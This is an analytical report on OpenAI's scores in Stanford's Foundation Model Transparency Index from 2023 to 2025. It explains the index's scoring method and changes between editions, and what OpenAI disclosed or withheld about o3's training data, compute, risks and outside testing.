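# OpenAI's scores in the Stanford Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

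## How the index scores a company

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much AI companies tell the public about the models they build. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or o3, that is trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) leads the index and has published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Each edition scores a company out of 100 for its flagship model, the single model that represents the company that year. OpenAI scored 48, then 49, then 35. The team changed part of the scoring procedure in both later editions, which affects how to read these scores.

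### Purpose and makers

The index's team comes from CRFM; its parent, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI); the MIT Media Lab; and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a five-member board, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, advises on design and presentation.

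Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) justified the index by comparing foundation models with social media. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* argued that social media companies had hidden how they moderated content and shared user data, that this secrecy contributed to serious harm, and that foundation models were heading the same way. It cited OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4, in which the company declined to give the model's size, its training hardware or how it had built the dataset. The researchers proposed a composite index, a tool from social science that combines many small measurements into one number per country or company, as the United Nations' Human Development Index does. This makes comparison easy, and the makers hope it will embarrass those with low scores. Stanford HAI describes the aim as to "measure and improve transparency in the AI industry". The makers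 also hoped to guide regulators, as Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explained at the launch.

The index measures public disclosure, not whether a model is safe, accurate or useful, or whether the company behaves well. For example, to earn the 2025 indicator's point on data workers (the people who write and label training examples), a company must state what the workers earn, where most of them live and what protections they have. The company can earn the point whatever the wage is, and even by stating that it does not know. Bommasani and colleagues conceded in 2023 that transparency is not responsibility, that companies can use it as a show to deflect scrutiny, and that a published metric invites gaming.

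Within days of the first edition's release, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) attacked it in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. Introducing the critique, Nathan Lambert described transparency as openness in good faith and complained that the index defined it in a way that suited technology companies. The disagreement is partly about what should earn points. In the 2025 edition, a company earns one point directly for releasing its model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work, which outsiders can use to run and study it), but it can earn far more by answering questions about policies and procedures.

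### From 100 questions to a score

Each edition of the index has 100 indicators, or yes-or-no questions about disclosure. They are divided into three groups, ranging from the resources used to build a model to the people who use it.

| Group | Indicators in 2023 and 2024 | Indicators in 2025 | Subjects in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 32 | 34 | Training data, compute, training methods, cost, staffing |
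| Model | 33 | 30 | Basic properties, access, capabilities, risks, safeguards, release |
| Downstream | 35 | 36 | Usage, impact, monitoring after release, usage policies, accountability |

Each indicator is worth one point, and a company's score is the total. A subject's weight therefore depends on how many indicators cover it. In 2025, the three subdomains on training data are worth 20 points in total, compute is worth 9, and accountability, which includes whistleblower protection, is worth 3. Some indicators are also related, so a single decision not to disclose something can lose a company several points. For example, a company that will not name its sources of synthetic data (data generated by other models) will probably also miss the point for explaining what it used each source for.

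The team and the company first agree on a flagship model, based on the resources spent on it, its capabilities and its effect on society. A transparency report is then compiled, with an answer for each of the 100 indicators. Two members of the team independently score each answer 0 or 1, then discuss any differences until they agree. The company sees the provisional scores and can object or supply more information before the team decides the final score.

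The index gives no half points. Bommasani and colleagues chose this in 2023 because a single threshold is simpler to apply and leaves less room for subjective judgment. The drawback is that a partial answer scores the same as no answer.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, like the reports for other companies, lists each indicator with its score, the company's answer, the team's reasons, the criteria and a model answer. For the 2025 indicator on training hardware, the model answer is "Our model was trained using 1000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs." (GPUs are the chips that do most of the computing in training.) A company that wrote "we use NVIDIA GPUs" would get no points, because the sentence describes its general practice rather than the hardware for the named model, and gives no number. "We trained this model on NVIDIA H100s" would also get no points, because it still lacks the number. The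 number only needs to be accurate to one significant figure, and the company can leave out how it connected the chips.

Meta's answer for its Llama 4 model fell short of this requirement. Meta named the chip and gave the total hours of chip time, 7.38 million, but left out how many chips it had used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a step back from Meta's answer the year before, which was 16,000 NVIDIA A100s. The Israeli company AI21 Labs also became vaguer. In 2024 it gave exact counts for two kinds of chip, and in 2025 it wrote of "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60:40 between NVIDIA and Google. The change didn't affect its score because the answer still included a type and a number.

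In 2025, two scorers assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators each and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements before any discussion, compared with 85.2% in 2023 and 85.3% in 2024. The 138 disagreements in 2025 average between ten and eleven indicators per company, which is significant when seven of the 13 companies scored between 26 and 46. Discussion settled all of them, and disagreements can fall in either direction, so the error in a final score should be much smaller than that. The raw agreement rate probably understates slightly how much the scores depend on the scorer, because many companies gave no answer at all on whole subjects, and scorers are unlikely to disagree about a missing answer.

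A company's response changes its score more visibly. In 2025, companies had a week to send their first reply, and many then exchanged emails and held video meetings with the team. On average, they clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points between the provisional and final versions. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. Most of the changes followed from what companies told the team, though a few came from the team applying its standards more consistently across companies. A score therefore partly reflects how much staff time a company was willing to give to the exercise, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

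### Three ways of gathering the answers

In 2023 the team gathered all the information itself, using only what the companies had published by 15 September. It excluded press reports and anything that clients or governments might know privately. All ten companies responded to their provisional scores, and eight contested some of them.

For the second edition, the team kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for awarding each point, but asked companies to write reports instead of searching the web for the information itself. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that web searches could miss information, and that what researchers found often related only indirectly to an indicator, so scoring required more judgement. They add that searching was expensive and gave companies no opportunity to disclose anything new. Of the 19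 companies the team approached, 14 sent reports.

After the change, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This added 14.2 points to the average score, which rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. The rise is real in that the information became public when the team published the reports. But the 2024 scores measure what companies will disclose in response to a list of questions, rather than what a diligent outsider could find, as in 2023. In a footnote, the 2024 team asked whether information counts as transparent if a thorough search fails to find it.

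In 2025 the team asked 23 companies to write a report and only 7 agreed, so the share agreeing fell from 74% to 30%. One company that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. The team did not want to leave out important companies, so for some of them it went back to searching for the information itself. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer wrote their own reports, and the team wrote those for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

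For those six companies, the researchers used an AI agent that could run up to ten web searches per indicator on the company's own sites and read the documents it found. On average, it found additional material for 13 indicators per company, and for 8 it missed material that the researchers had found. It also returned a fair amount of material that only looked relevant, so people checked everything. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 4, one of the models under review. It had no part in the scoring, which the researchers did themselves.

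Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that did not. This is partly because outsiders cannot see some information, such as a company's internal organisation chart. But the companies that declined may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking at six indicators that depend on something necessarily public, such as terms of use or a log of changes to the model. A company's help should make no difference on these indicators, yet companies that wrote their own reports scored 4.6 out of 6, against 3.5 for the others, so both explanations probably hold. OpenAI wrote its own report in 2024 and 2025, so the method used to score it changed only once, between 2023 and 2024.

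### The 2025 rewrite

The bigger change in 2025 was to the indicators. Of the 100 in the third edition, 55 are new, 36 are modified, split or merged versions of older ones, and 9 are unchanged.

The team deliberately made some requirements stricter because it had come to think that it was giving points for statements of no use to anyone. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but it must now list the capabilities it specifically optimised for during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The standard for reproducible evaluations, which had been unclear, now requires a company to publish the code and prompts so that an outsider can rerun the test.

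Other changes reflect developments in the industry, with new indicators on synthetic data, the protocols that let AI agents work with other software, and commitments to governments. Another group of indicators covers the company more than the model, including its organisation chart, its plans for future models and any body that reviews a model before release.

Some changes made points easier to earn. Where the team had found that companies disclosed nothing, it often narrowed the question to the five largest items, such as the top five sources of licensed data instead of a complete list. It also began to give companies credit when another party holds the information. A company that rents its computers and cannot find out how much energy they used can earn the energy point by explaining what information it lacks and why. If a contract forbids disclosure, a company can generally earn the point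 by saying so clearly.

A company's 2024 and 2025 scores therefore come from two largely different tests. Wan and colleagues give several possible reasons why the average fell from 58 to 41, including the new indicators, the different set of companies, the different ways of reporting and real changes in what companies disclose. They use the 9 unchanged indicators for the closest comparison over time, but these are a weak basis for judging any one company. The advisory board and three outside researchers, including Lambert, the critic of the first edition, reviewed the new list of indicators before the team used it.

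### Conflicts of interest

Several of the index's authors have worked for companies that they score, and the 2025 paper lists these ties. Most recently, Kevin Klyman, one of the paper's lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. The paper states that all scores were final before he took the job, that he had no further part in the project, and that Rishi Bommasani, another lead author, independently reviewed his contributions. The paper's timeline, however, shows scores being finalised from September to December. That stage also included the companies' checks of the finished reports, the writing of the paper and the release, so the scores could still have been final before Klyman took the job, but the paper does not give the date.

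Among the other authors, Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024, Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020, and Percy Liang worked as a researcher at Google more than a decade ago and later consulted for Microsoft. Liang also co-founded Together AI, which is not among the companies scored. No author lists a past or present job at OpenAI. CRFM and HAI have relationships with many of the companies in the index, including partnerships with Google and IBM, whose 95 in 2025 is the highest score in any edition. The authors state that these relationships did not affect the results. Outsiders can check this to some degree because the published reports give the answer and reasoning behind every point.

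## OpenAI's scores and rank in three editions

The index scored OpenAI on GPT-4 in its first two editions and on o3, a newer model trained to reason before it answers, in the third. OpenAI's score barely changed from 2023 to 2024, then fell 14 points in 2025.

| Edition | Model | OpenAI's score | Average score | Rank among all companies | Rank among the six in every edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
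| October 2023 | GPT-4 | 48 | 37 | 3rd of 10 | 2nd |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 | 49 | 58 | 11th of 14 | 4th |
| December 2025 | o3 | 35 | 40.69 | 7th of 13 | 5th |

The six companies in every edition are AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues give 2025 scores of 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta, but misprint them as 43 and 28 in one passage. The scores of 46 and 31 fit the published average, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also gives Meta 31.

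### Standing among the other companies

OpenAI's score rose by one point between 2023 and 2024, but it went from 11 points above the average to 9 below because other companies gained far more. AI21 Labs, for example, rose from 25 to 75, as The Decoder's *AI companies make progress on AI transparency* (2024) reported. A change of model can't explain the difference between AI21 Labs and OpenAI, because Bommasani and colleagues list both among the three companies that kept the same flagship model for both editions. The 100 questions were also the same. Meta, the third company, gained 6 points.

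OpenAI's 2024 transparency report added little to what was already public. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), most of the points rest on the GPT-4 technical report and system card of March 2023, or on OpenAI web pages archived between July and September 2023, all of which the team could have used for the first edition. One point based on new information concerns detecting machine-written text. OpenAI wrote that it had released a detection tool and then withdrawn it because it was not accurate enough, and under the rules a company could earn the point by reporting that it had no such mechanism. A one-point change means little in any case, given how often the two scorers disagreed at first.

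In 2025 OpenAI lost 14 points, yet its distance from the average shrank from 9 points to just under 6, mostly because the companies in the index changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged 21.5. Some of the best performers of 2024 had dropped out, including the developers of StarCoder, which ranked first, and the German developer of Luminous, which tied for second according to The Asia Business Daily's *‘GPT-4·Gemini Ultra’ AI Transparency Ranks Low* (2024).

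The nine companies that appear in both editions make a fairer comparison. Their average fell from about 55 in 2024 to about 49 in 2025, while OpenAI went from 6 points below that average to 14 points below it.

The rank among all companies has the same problem. OpenAI's move from 11th to 7th came from a change in which companies were scored, not from a recovery. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, OpenAI fell each time, from second to fourth to fifth. Its fourth place in 2024 could easily have been third or fifth, because Anthropic scored 51, OpenAI 49 and Google 47. Its fifth place in 2025 is a little firmer, because it scored 4 points below Amazon and 4 above Meta.

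### Which groups of questions cost OpenAI points

Adding up the individual points in OpenAI's reports gives its result for each of the three groups.

| Group | OpenAI, 2024 | Average, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Average, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 7 of 32 (22%) | 46% | 1 of 34 (3%) | 27% |
| Model | 20 of 33 (61%) | 61% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 46% |
| Downstream | 22 of 35 (63%) | 65% | 21 of 36 (58%) | 49% |

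OpenAI scored below average in both 2024 and 2025 because it withheld information about how it built its models, which the index covers in its upstream group. In 2024, nearly all of its nine-point shortfall came from that group. It matched the average on the model group and came close to it downstream. In 2025, it was about eight points below average upstream and about three points above average downstream.

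The model and downstream rows are harder to compare across years because the team moved several questions about releases and updates from the downstream group to the model group for the 2025 edition. Five of o3's 13 model points are for such subjects, including the change log and the terms of use. Together, the two groups fell from 42 points out of 68 to 34 out of 66, a loss of eight points. The other six points of the overall drop came from the upstream group.

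### How much of the loss is less disclosure

An exact split would require scoring o3 on the old questions or GPT-4 on the new ones. But the two transparency reports give the reasoning behind each point, so a rough estimate is possible.

The best evidence comes from the nine questions the team left unchanged. A comparison of OpenAI's two reports identifies three of them, all upstream, which cover the training hardware, the stages of development and the aim of each stage. OpenAI earned no point for hardware in either year. It earned the other two points for GPT-4 because the system card described pretraining, reinforcement learning from human feedback (further training based on people's judgements of the model's answers) and additional steering using other models, and gave some explanation of their purpose.

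OpenAI earned no credit for o3 on disclosing its training stages or their aims. In Stanford CRFM's report on o3, OpenAI's answer on stages was that it had scaled up reinforcement learning by another order of magnitude, which describes only one stage. Only about half the companies disclosed stages and aims in 2025, fewer than in earlier editions.

The compute provider is a third point that OpenAI clearly lost. The GPT-4 technical report identified Microsoft Azure, but OpenAI gave no answer for o3. The team had renamed and shortened the question, but still listed the same kinds of acceptable answer, including Azure by name. Nine of the 13 companies earned this point in 2025, and it was the only compute point that most of them earned.

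Wan and colleagues also highlight enforcement of usage rules. The GPT-4 system card said that reviewers and automated classifiers looked for misuse, and that OpenAI could warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking the rules. The passage Wan and colleagues quote from the o3 system card says only that the model can refuse to call its image generator when a prompt may violate OpenAI's policies.

This is less information, but OpenAI may not have lost a point for it. OpenAI earned three of the five points on usage policy in 2025. Every company earned the two points for stating who may use the model and for what. OpenAI therefore earned one of the other three, which cover enforcement methods, enforcement statistics and regional differences. That point could be for enforcement methods.

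OpenAI lost some points because it left answers blank. In 2024 it earned a point because its website named the channels through which people could use GPT-4: ChatGPT Plus, its Playground site and its API, which lets other software call the model. In 2025 companies were asked for their top five channels, with some basis for ranking them, and OpenAI left the answer blank, although it named both ChatGPT and the API in its answer on release stages in the same report. Nine companies earned the point.

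OpenAI lost other points because the test changed, most clearly on the basic description of the model. In 2024, input modalities, output modalities, components, size and architecture were worth one point each. (Modalities are the kinds of material a model takes in or produces, such as text and images.) OpenAI earned the two points for modalities and missed the other three. In 2025, the five were combined into a single point that a company earns only by disclosing all of them. The scorers noted that OpenAI's public documentation gave o3's modalities, but they awarded no point because the size and architecture were missing. GPT-4 would not have earned the combined point either, so OpenAI lost two points without disclosing any less.

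Several other points went the same way:

- GPT-4 earned a point for having a central document such as a system card, and another for letting outsiders query the model. The 2025 list has no direct equivalent of either, though OpenAI published a system card for o3 and sells access to it.
- The old rules assumed that anyone could reproduce results on standard public benchmarks. To meet the stricter 2025 rule, OpenAI pointed to two public collections of its evaluation code, which the scorers found did not cover all of its results.
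- GPT-4 earned a point for a general description of its capabilities. OpenAI's launch post for o3 described strengths in coding, mathematics, science and visual tasks, which would probably have been enough under the old rules. It did not meet the new requirement to list what OpenAI had optimised for in post-training.
- GPT-4 also earned points for describing how OpenAI filtered harmful material and personal information from the training data. The o3 system card mentions both kinds of filtering, but the 2025 questions require an account of all the processing.

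These changes removed about eight points for information that OpenAI still publishes in some form. This estimate depends on guessing how the scorers would have applied the old rules to o3.

OpenAI also earned points on the new test that it could not have earned before, such as one for describing how it protects the model's weights from theft. It disclosed more than it used to on one subject, its evaluations of harms. OpenAI missed both points on this subject for GPT-4 because the scorers found the evaluations not rigorous enough, but it earned the 2025 point for o3 with quantitative results for each risk it had listed.

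Three of the 14 lost points are clearly due to less disclosure, and a fourth, on enforcement, could be too. Much of the rest comes from the changed test, and some comes from blank answers on matters that were already public.

That doesn't explain all of the remaining drop, because every company faced the same new test. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6. These companies are reasonable comparisons because, like OpenAI, they keep the weights of their flagship models private. OpenAI's score fell more than twice as far as any of theirs, partly because it missed points that most companies earned. Nine of the 13 companies disclosed which agent protocols they support, and nine published a roadmap of future models or products. OpenAI gave no answer to either question.

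### Whether writing its own report helped OpenAI

OpenAI wrote its own report in both 2024 and 2025. This made it more cooperative than most of the industry, including Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote reports only in 2024.

In 2025 the seven reports that companies wrote themselves averaged 54 points, and the six that the index team wrote averaged 25. This gap doesn't prove that writing a report raises a company's score, since a company that already intends to disclose a lot has more reason to take part.

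IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which averaged 78, also account for much of the gap. The other four companies that wrote their own reports (Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 36.5. Anthropic scored 46, higher than any of those four.

Anthropic is the most useful comparison for OpenAI because the two companies received the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Of the other 15, Anthropic earned 13 and OpenAI earned 2. OpenAI earned its two for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, and for its policy on keeping and deleting user data. Anthropic described its bounty without giving key terms, and did not make clear how a deletion request affects data already set aside for training.

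Anthropic still responded at length to its draft scores, and Wan and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it spent more or less effort on the exercise than the year before. Its score of 46 shows that a company can do fairly well without writing the first draft, but not how a company would do with no contact at all.

Of the two companies that stopped writing reports, Anthropic lost 5 points and Mistral lost 37. Mistral had also changed its flagship from a model with public weights to a closed one, so its drop can't be attributed to the missing report.

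Writing its own report helps a company most on the upstream indicators. Only companies that did so earned the point on 59% of upstream indicators, compared with 17% of model indicators and 22% of downstream indicators. OpenAI earned one of the 34 upstream points, so it got almost none of this benefit.

The 2024 change of method comes closer to testing how reporting affects scores. The three companies that kept the same model made uneven gains, which suggests that a report can raise a score a great deal if the company uses it to publish new information.

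### No 2026 edition so far

No 2026 edition of the index appears to have come out by early December 2026. The paper that Wan and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 covers the 2025 edition. OpenAI's latest score is therefore still 35, for the model that was its flagship in May 2025.

The next edition may show more disclosure about training data because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they train on. Wan and colleagues designed their 2025 data questions to match the EU's template for this summary, and they expect the requirement to raise scores from 2026 onwards. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act, but developers must publish the summary whether or not they sign.

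## What OpenAI disclosed and withheld about o3

According to Stanford CRFM's full report, OpenAI answered 50 of the 100 questions about o3, left the rest blank, and earned 35 points. Fifteen of its answers therefore earned no point, so strict marking can explain at most 15 of the 65 missing points. Changes to the test could still explain some of the blanks, because many of the questions were new.

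The blanks cluster in a few subjects. The averages below are from Wan and colleagues.

| Subject | OpenAI's points | OpenAI | Average of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 1 of 12 | 8% | 31% |
| Data properties | 0 of 5 | 0% | 15% |
| Compute | 0 of 9 | 0% | 26% |
| Model information | 0 of 4 | 0% | 38% |
| Model access | 0 of 4 | 0% | 40% |
| Capabilities | 1 of 4 | 25% | 40% |
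| Risks | 3 of 5 | 60% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 4 of 5 | 80% | 37% |
| Release | 5 of 8 | 63% | 69% |
| Usage data | 1 of 5 | 20% | 25% |
| Impact | 1 of 7 | 14% | 29% |
| Monitoring after release | 5 of 7 | 71% | 43% |
| Model behaviour policy | 3 of 4 | 75% | 67% |
| Usage policy | 3 of 5 | 60% | 69% |
| Safeguards in products | 5 of 5 | 100% | 75% |

OpenAI also earned all three points on accountability and none of the eight on data processing, training methods, cost and staffing.

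### Training data

OpenAI earned its only upstream point for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining that website owners can keep it out by blocking its IP addresses or by using robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should avoid.

To describe how it acquired its data, OpenAI repeated a sentence from the o3 system card, which lists "information that is publicly available on the internet", information accessed through partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". To earn the point, a company must state which of seven methods it used, such as crawling the web, licensing data or generating data with other models. OpenAI's sentence doesn't make this clear, because publicly available information could come from a crawler or a ready-made dataset, and the last phrase groups ChatGPT's users with paid staff. The sentence also doesn't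 mention synthetic data.

OpenAI left the other ten questions on acquisition blank, along with all five on the size and make-up of the data. It had already published information on the subject of at least one of these questions. It did not answer how users learn that their data goes into training, but its answer on data retention, later in the same report, explained that users can opt out of training and cited a help page on the subject.

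Most companies disclose little about their training data. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, and only five companies said how much data they used for training.

### The EU summary for GPT-5.2

European law has since made OpenAI disclose more. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) follows the EU template that the index's data questions match. OpenAI dated it 30 July 2026, more than seven months after putting the model on the European market and three days before AI Act penalties were due to begin.

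The index team has not scored this summary, and GPT-5.2 is a later model than o3. The table is therefore an unofficial assessment of the summary against the 2025 index's 20 data indicators.

| Indicator | What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.2 | Would it earn the point? |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition methods | Public datasets, crawling, private third-party data, user data, vendors' work, synthetic data | Probably |
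| Crawler and opt-out | GPTBot and robots.txt | Yes |
| Largest public datasets | Common Crawl by name, others by type | Probably not |
| Sources of user data | Products "such as ChatGPT, and Codex" | Possibly |
| Notice to users | Links to a help page and a privacy portal | Possibly |
| Licensed data: sources, payment (2 points) | Partnerships, with no partner named | No |
| Human-made data: sources, instructions, labour (3 points) | Vendors and "experienced professionals", unnamed | No |
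| Sources of synthetic data | GPT-5, the o-series and the GPT-4 family, plus unnamed specialised models | Possibly |
| Purpose of synthetic data | Filling gaps in scarce subjects, languages and tasks | Possibly |
| Processing: methods, purpose, techniques (3 points) | Deduplication and several kinds of filtering, without a complete list | Probably not |
| Size | A range for each kind of data | No |
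| Languages and subject areas (2 points) | General descriptions, no proportions | No |
| Outside access, replicability (2 points) | Nothing | No |

On this reading, OpenAI would earn two to six of the 20 points, compared with one for o3. Wan and colleagues expected the law to raise scores on training data, but OpenAI's gain looks modest.

The template accounts for part of this, because a company can comply fully with it on size and still get no points for size from the index. The template requires only a range, while the index requires a figure accurate to one significant digit. For text, OpenAI ticked the top range, "More than 10 trillion tokens" (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes). For video, it ticked 10,000 to 1 million hours, a range whose upper limit is a hundred times its lower limit.

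OpenAI gave vague answers to other questions. When asked whether it had commercial licences with rightsholders, it selected "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No", and described broad partnerships that may include access to archives. Under the heading for the most relevant domain names it had crawled, it listed only types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources.

The summary is clearer about user data. OpenAI ticked "No" for training on conversations with GPT-5.2 itself, presumably because the model had no users yet, and "Yes" for training on data from its other services. It added that its use of this data depends on users' privacy settings and opt-outs.

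### Compute

OpenAI answered none of the nine questions on compute. One was about its cloud provider, which it had named for GPT-4. The others cover the compute used for the final training run, the total including experiments, training time, hardware, energy, carbon emissions, water, and how the company divides its compute among teams.

OpenAI might have earned the points for energy, carbon and water by explaining that its cloud provider held the figures. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about environmental impact. Meta published an estimate of 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training Llama 4, and only IBM and Writer gave their total compute, energy and water use. Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most secretive about the models that outsiders believe took the most compute.

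OpenAI has not disclosed training compute for its later models either. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, looked at the leading models over time and found that developers had not reported training compute for any of them. For almost all of those from the past year, outside researchers could not make even a rough estimate, and their estimates for other models can be wrong by a factor of 30. Ritchie points out that the companies already know these numbers because they need them for regulators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent".

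OpenAI did release a different kind of technical data in November 2026, a record of its models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict text. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) called this "an excellent sign" in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Ritchie was still asking for the compute figures in December.

### Use and impact

OpenAI earned one of the five points on usage data, for its policy on keeping and deleting data. It keeps API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, and removes deleted ChatGPT conversations within the same period unless the law requires it to keep them longer. It did not disclose how much people use o3, in which countries or for what kinds of task, or list the channels from which it collects usage data. No company gave detailed figures on how much its models were used. Anthropic scored 60% on usage data, partly because it had published an analysis of a million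 conversations with Claude.

OpenAI earned one of the seven points on impact, for listing ChatGPT and Deep Research as its own products that run on o3. It gave no answer on the number of users, the split between consumers and businesses, the main outside products built on o3, its largest business customers or its government contracts.

OpenAI did submit evidence for the last impact point, which is for measuring the model's benefits. Most of it was test scores, which the scorers rejected because they wanted results from real-world tasks. But OpenAI also reported that outside experts had found o3 made 20% fewer major errors than its earlier model o1 on difficult real-world tasks. Since the criteria allow "any quantitative assessment" of benefits, the scorers could reasonably have awarded the point.

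Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI later published an addendum on sensitive conversations to the GPT-5 system card. They consider OpenAI significantly more open than Anthropic about effects on users' mental health, a topic that no indicator in the index covers.

### Risks, safeguards and monitoring

OpenAI did much better at disclosing o3's risks and how it addresses them. Before release, it tested the model in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. An internal group judged o3 to be below OpenAI's "High" threshold in all three, and OpenAI published the results in the system card. Only three other companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM) both evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release.

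OpenAI said it used post-training to teach o3 to put OpenAI's instructions above those of developers and users, to refuse to identify people in images, and to refuse high-risk biological requests. It also compared versions of the model with and without refusals, which showed how much the safeguards changed the model's behaviour. The scorers noted that this did not test each safeguard separately, but they gave OpenAI the point. The only safeguards point OpenAI missed was for releasing code that would let outsiders repeat the comparison, and no company earned it.

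OpenAI earned five of seven points for monitoring after release. It described its bug bounty, its process for reporting flaws, its legal protection for researchers who look for them, its handling of security incidents, and its work with American and British government testers. It left the question on misuse incidents blank. It did not earn the point on user feedback because, as it acknowledged, it does not publish a summary of the feedback it collects.

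The scorers were lenient on some of these points. One rule requires legal protection to cover flaws in AI behaviour as well as ordinary software bugs. OpenAI's protection comes from its bug bounty, which excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), and the scorers found its coverage of model problems unclear. OpenAI also earned the point for detecting machine-made content by describing the labels on images from DALL·E 3, a separate image generator that o3 can use, though it offered nothing comparable for o3's text.

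The full report also shows that OpenAI lost the point on enforcement of usage rules. Its third point on usage policy was for stating that its rules are the same in every region. Less disclosure only partly explains the loss. OpenAI described live monitoring and action against individual accounts in an answer about product safeguards, but not in its answer on enforcement. Including this there might have kept the point.

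### Outside testing

OpenAI answered three questions about outside access and testing with nearly the same passage and earned one point. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it named the testers as the American and British AI safety institutes and three independent groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI earned the point for disclosing whom it had engaged to evaluate risks. It earned none for special access because the list might not be complete, although the rule for the point it did earn also calls for figures on all such parties.

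OpenAI narrowly missed the indicator on testing before release, which requires a company to name the testers and disclose any payments and the terms of the testing, such as who controls publication. The terms and payments affect how far a reader can trust a favourable result. Some of this information was available from the testers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists o3 among its assessments and states that METR takes no compensation for them, though companies including OpenAI have provided access and tokens.

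OpenAI disclosed more in November 2025, after the period for companies to respond to their scores had ended. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included extracts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers must get OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and one extract makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester bound by it could not have published the missing terms on its own. OpenAI also said that it offers every outside tester money or free use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. It did not list who had accepted.

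A year later, OpenAI went further with a programme for assessors who work inside the company. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before findings were published. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, with protocols for publication, conflicts of interest and disputes.

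Apollo's terms are the clearest. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, and Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Under further terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The quoted terms also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for its six-week project.

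These arrangements supply much of the information about the terms of outside testing that the o3 report lacked. The indicator would also require OpenAI to disclose its financial dealings with each assessor, which a general policy on compensation does not do. This disclosure matters in Goodfire's case because Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part of the programme resembles contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. The new protocols also cover training and internal use of current models, so they provide no information about the terms on which outsiders tested o3.

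Critics of the programme have focused on access. Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Reasons for withholding

OpenAI's best-known explanation for withholding information is in the GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, which cited competition and the safety implications of large models. OpenAI gave almost no reasons in its answers about o3, except on the chain of thought, the text that o3 produces while working towards an answer. It shows users a summary of this text, and wrote that it did not want to expose an "unaligned chain of thought" directly. It cites confidentiality and factual accuracy as its reasons for controlling what testers publish.

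Google gave the index more specific reasons for withholding information about Gemini 2.5. It argued that details of training data could help attackers poison that data, and that figures on compute and architecture could reveal trade secrets or make the model easier to reverse-engineer. It said it withheld environmental figures because the industry has no standard way to measure them, and costs because they are confidential business information. Anthropic gave the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 indicators. OpenAI may share some of these reasons, but it did not give them for o3.

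Wan and colleagues add their own inferences about the industry, that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data and that heavy investment in compute gives companies a reason to treat compute as a competitive secret. OpenAI has not stated either reason.

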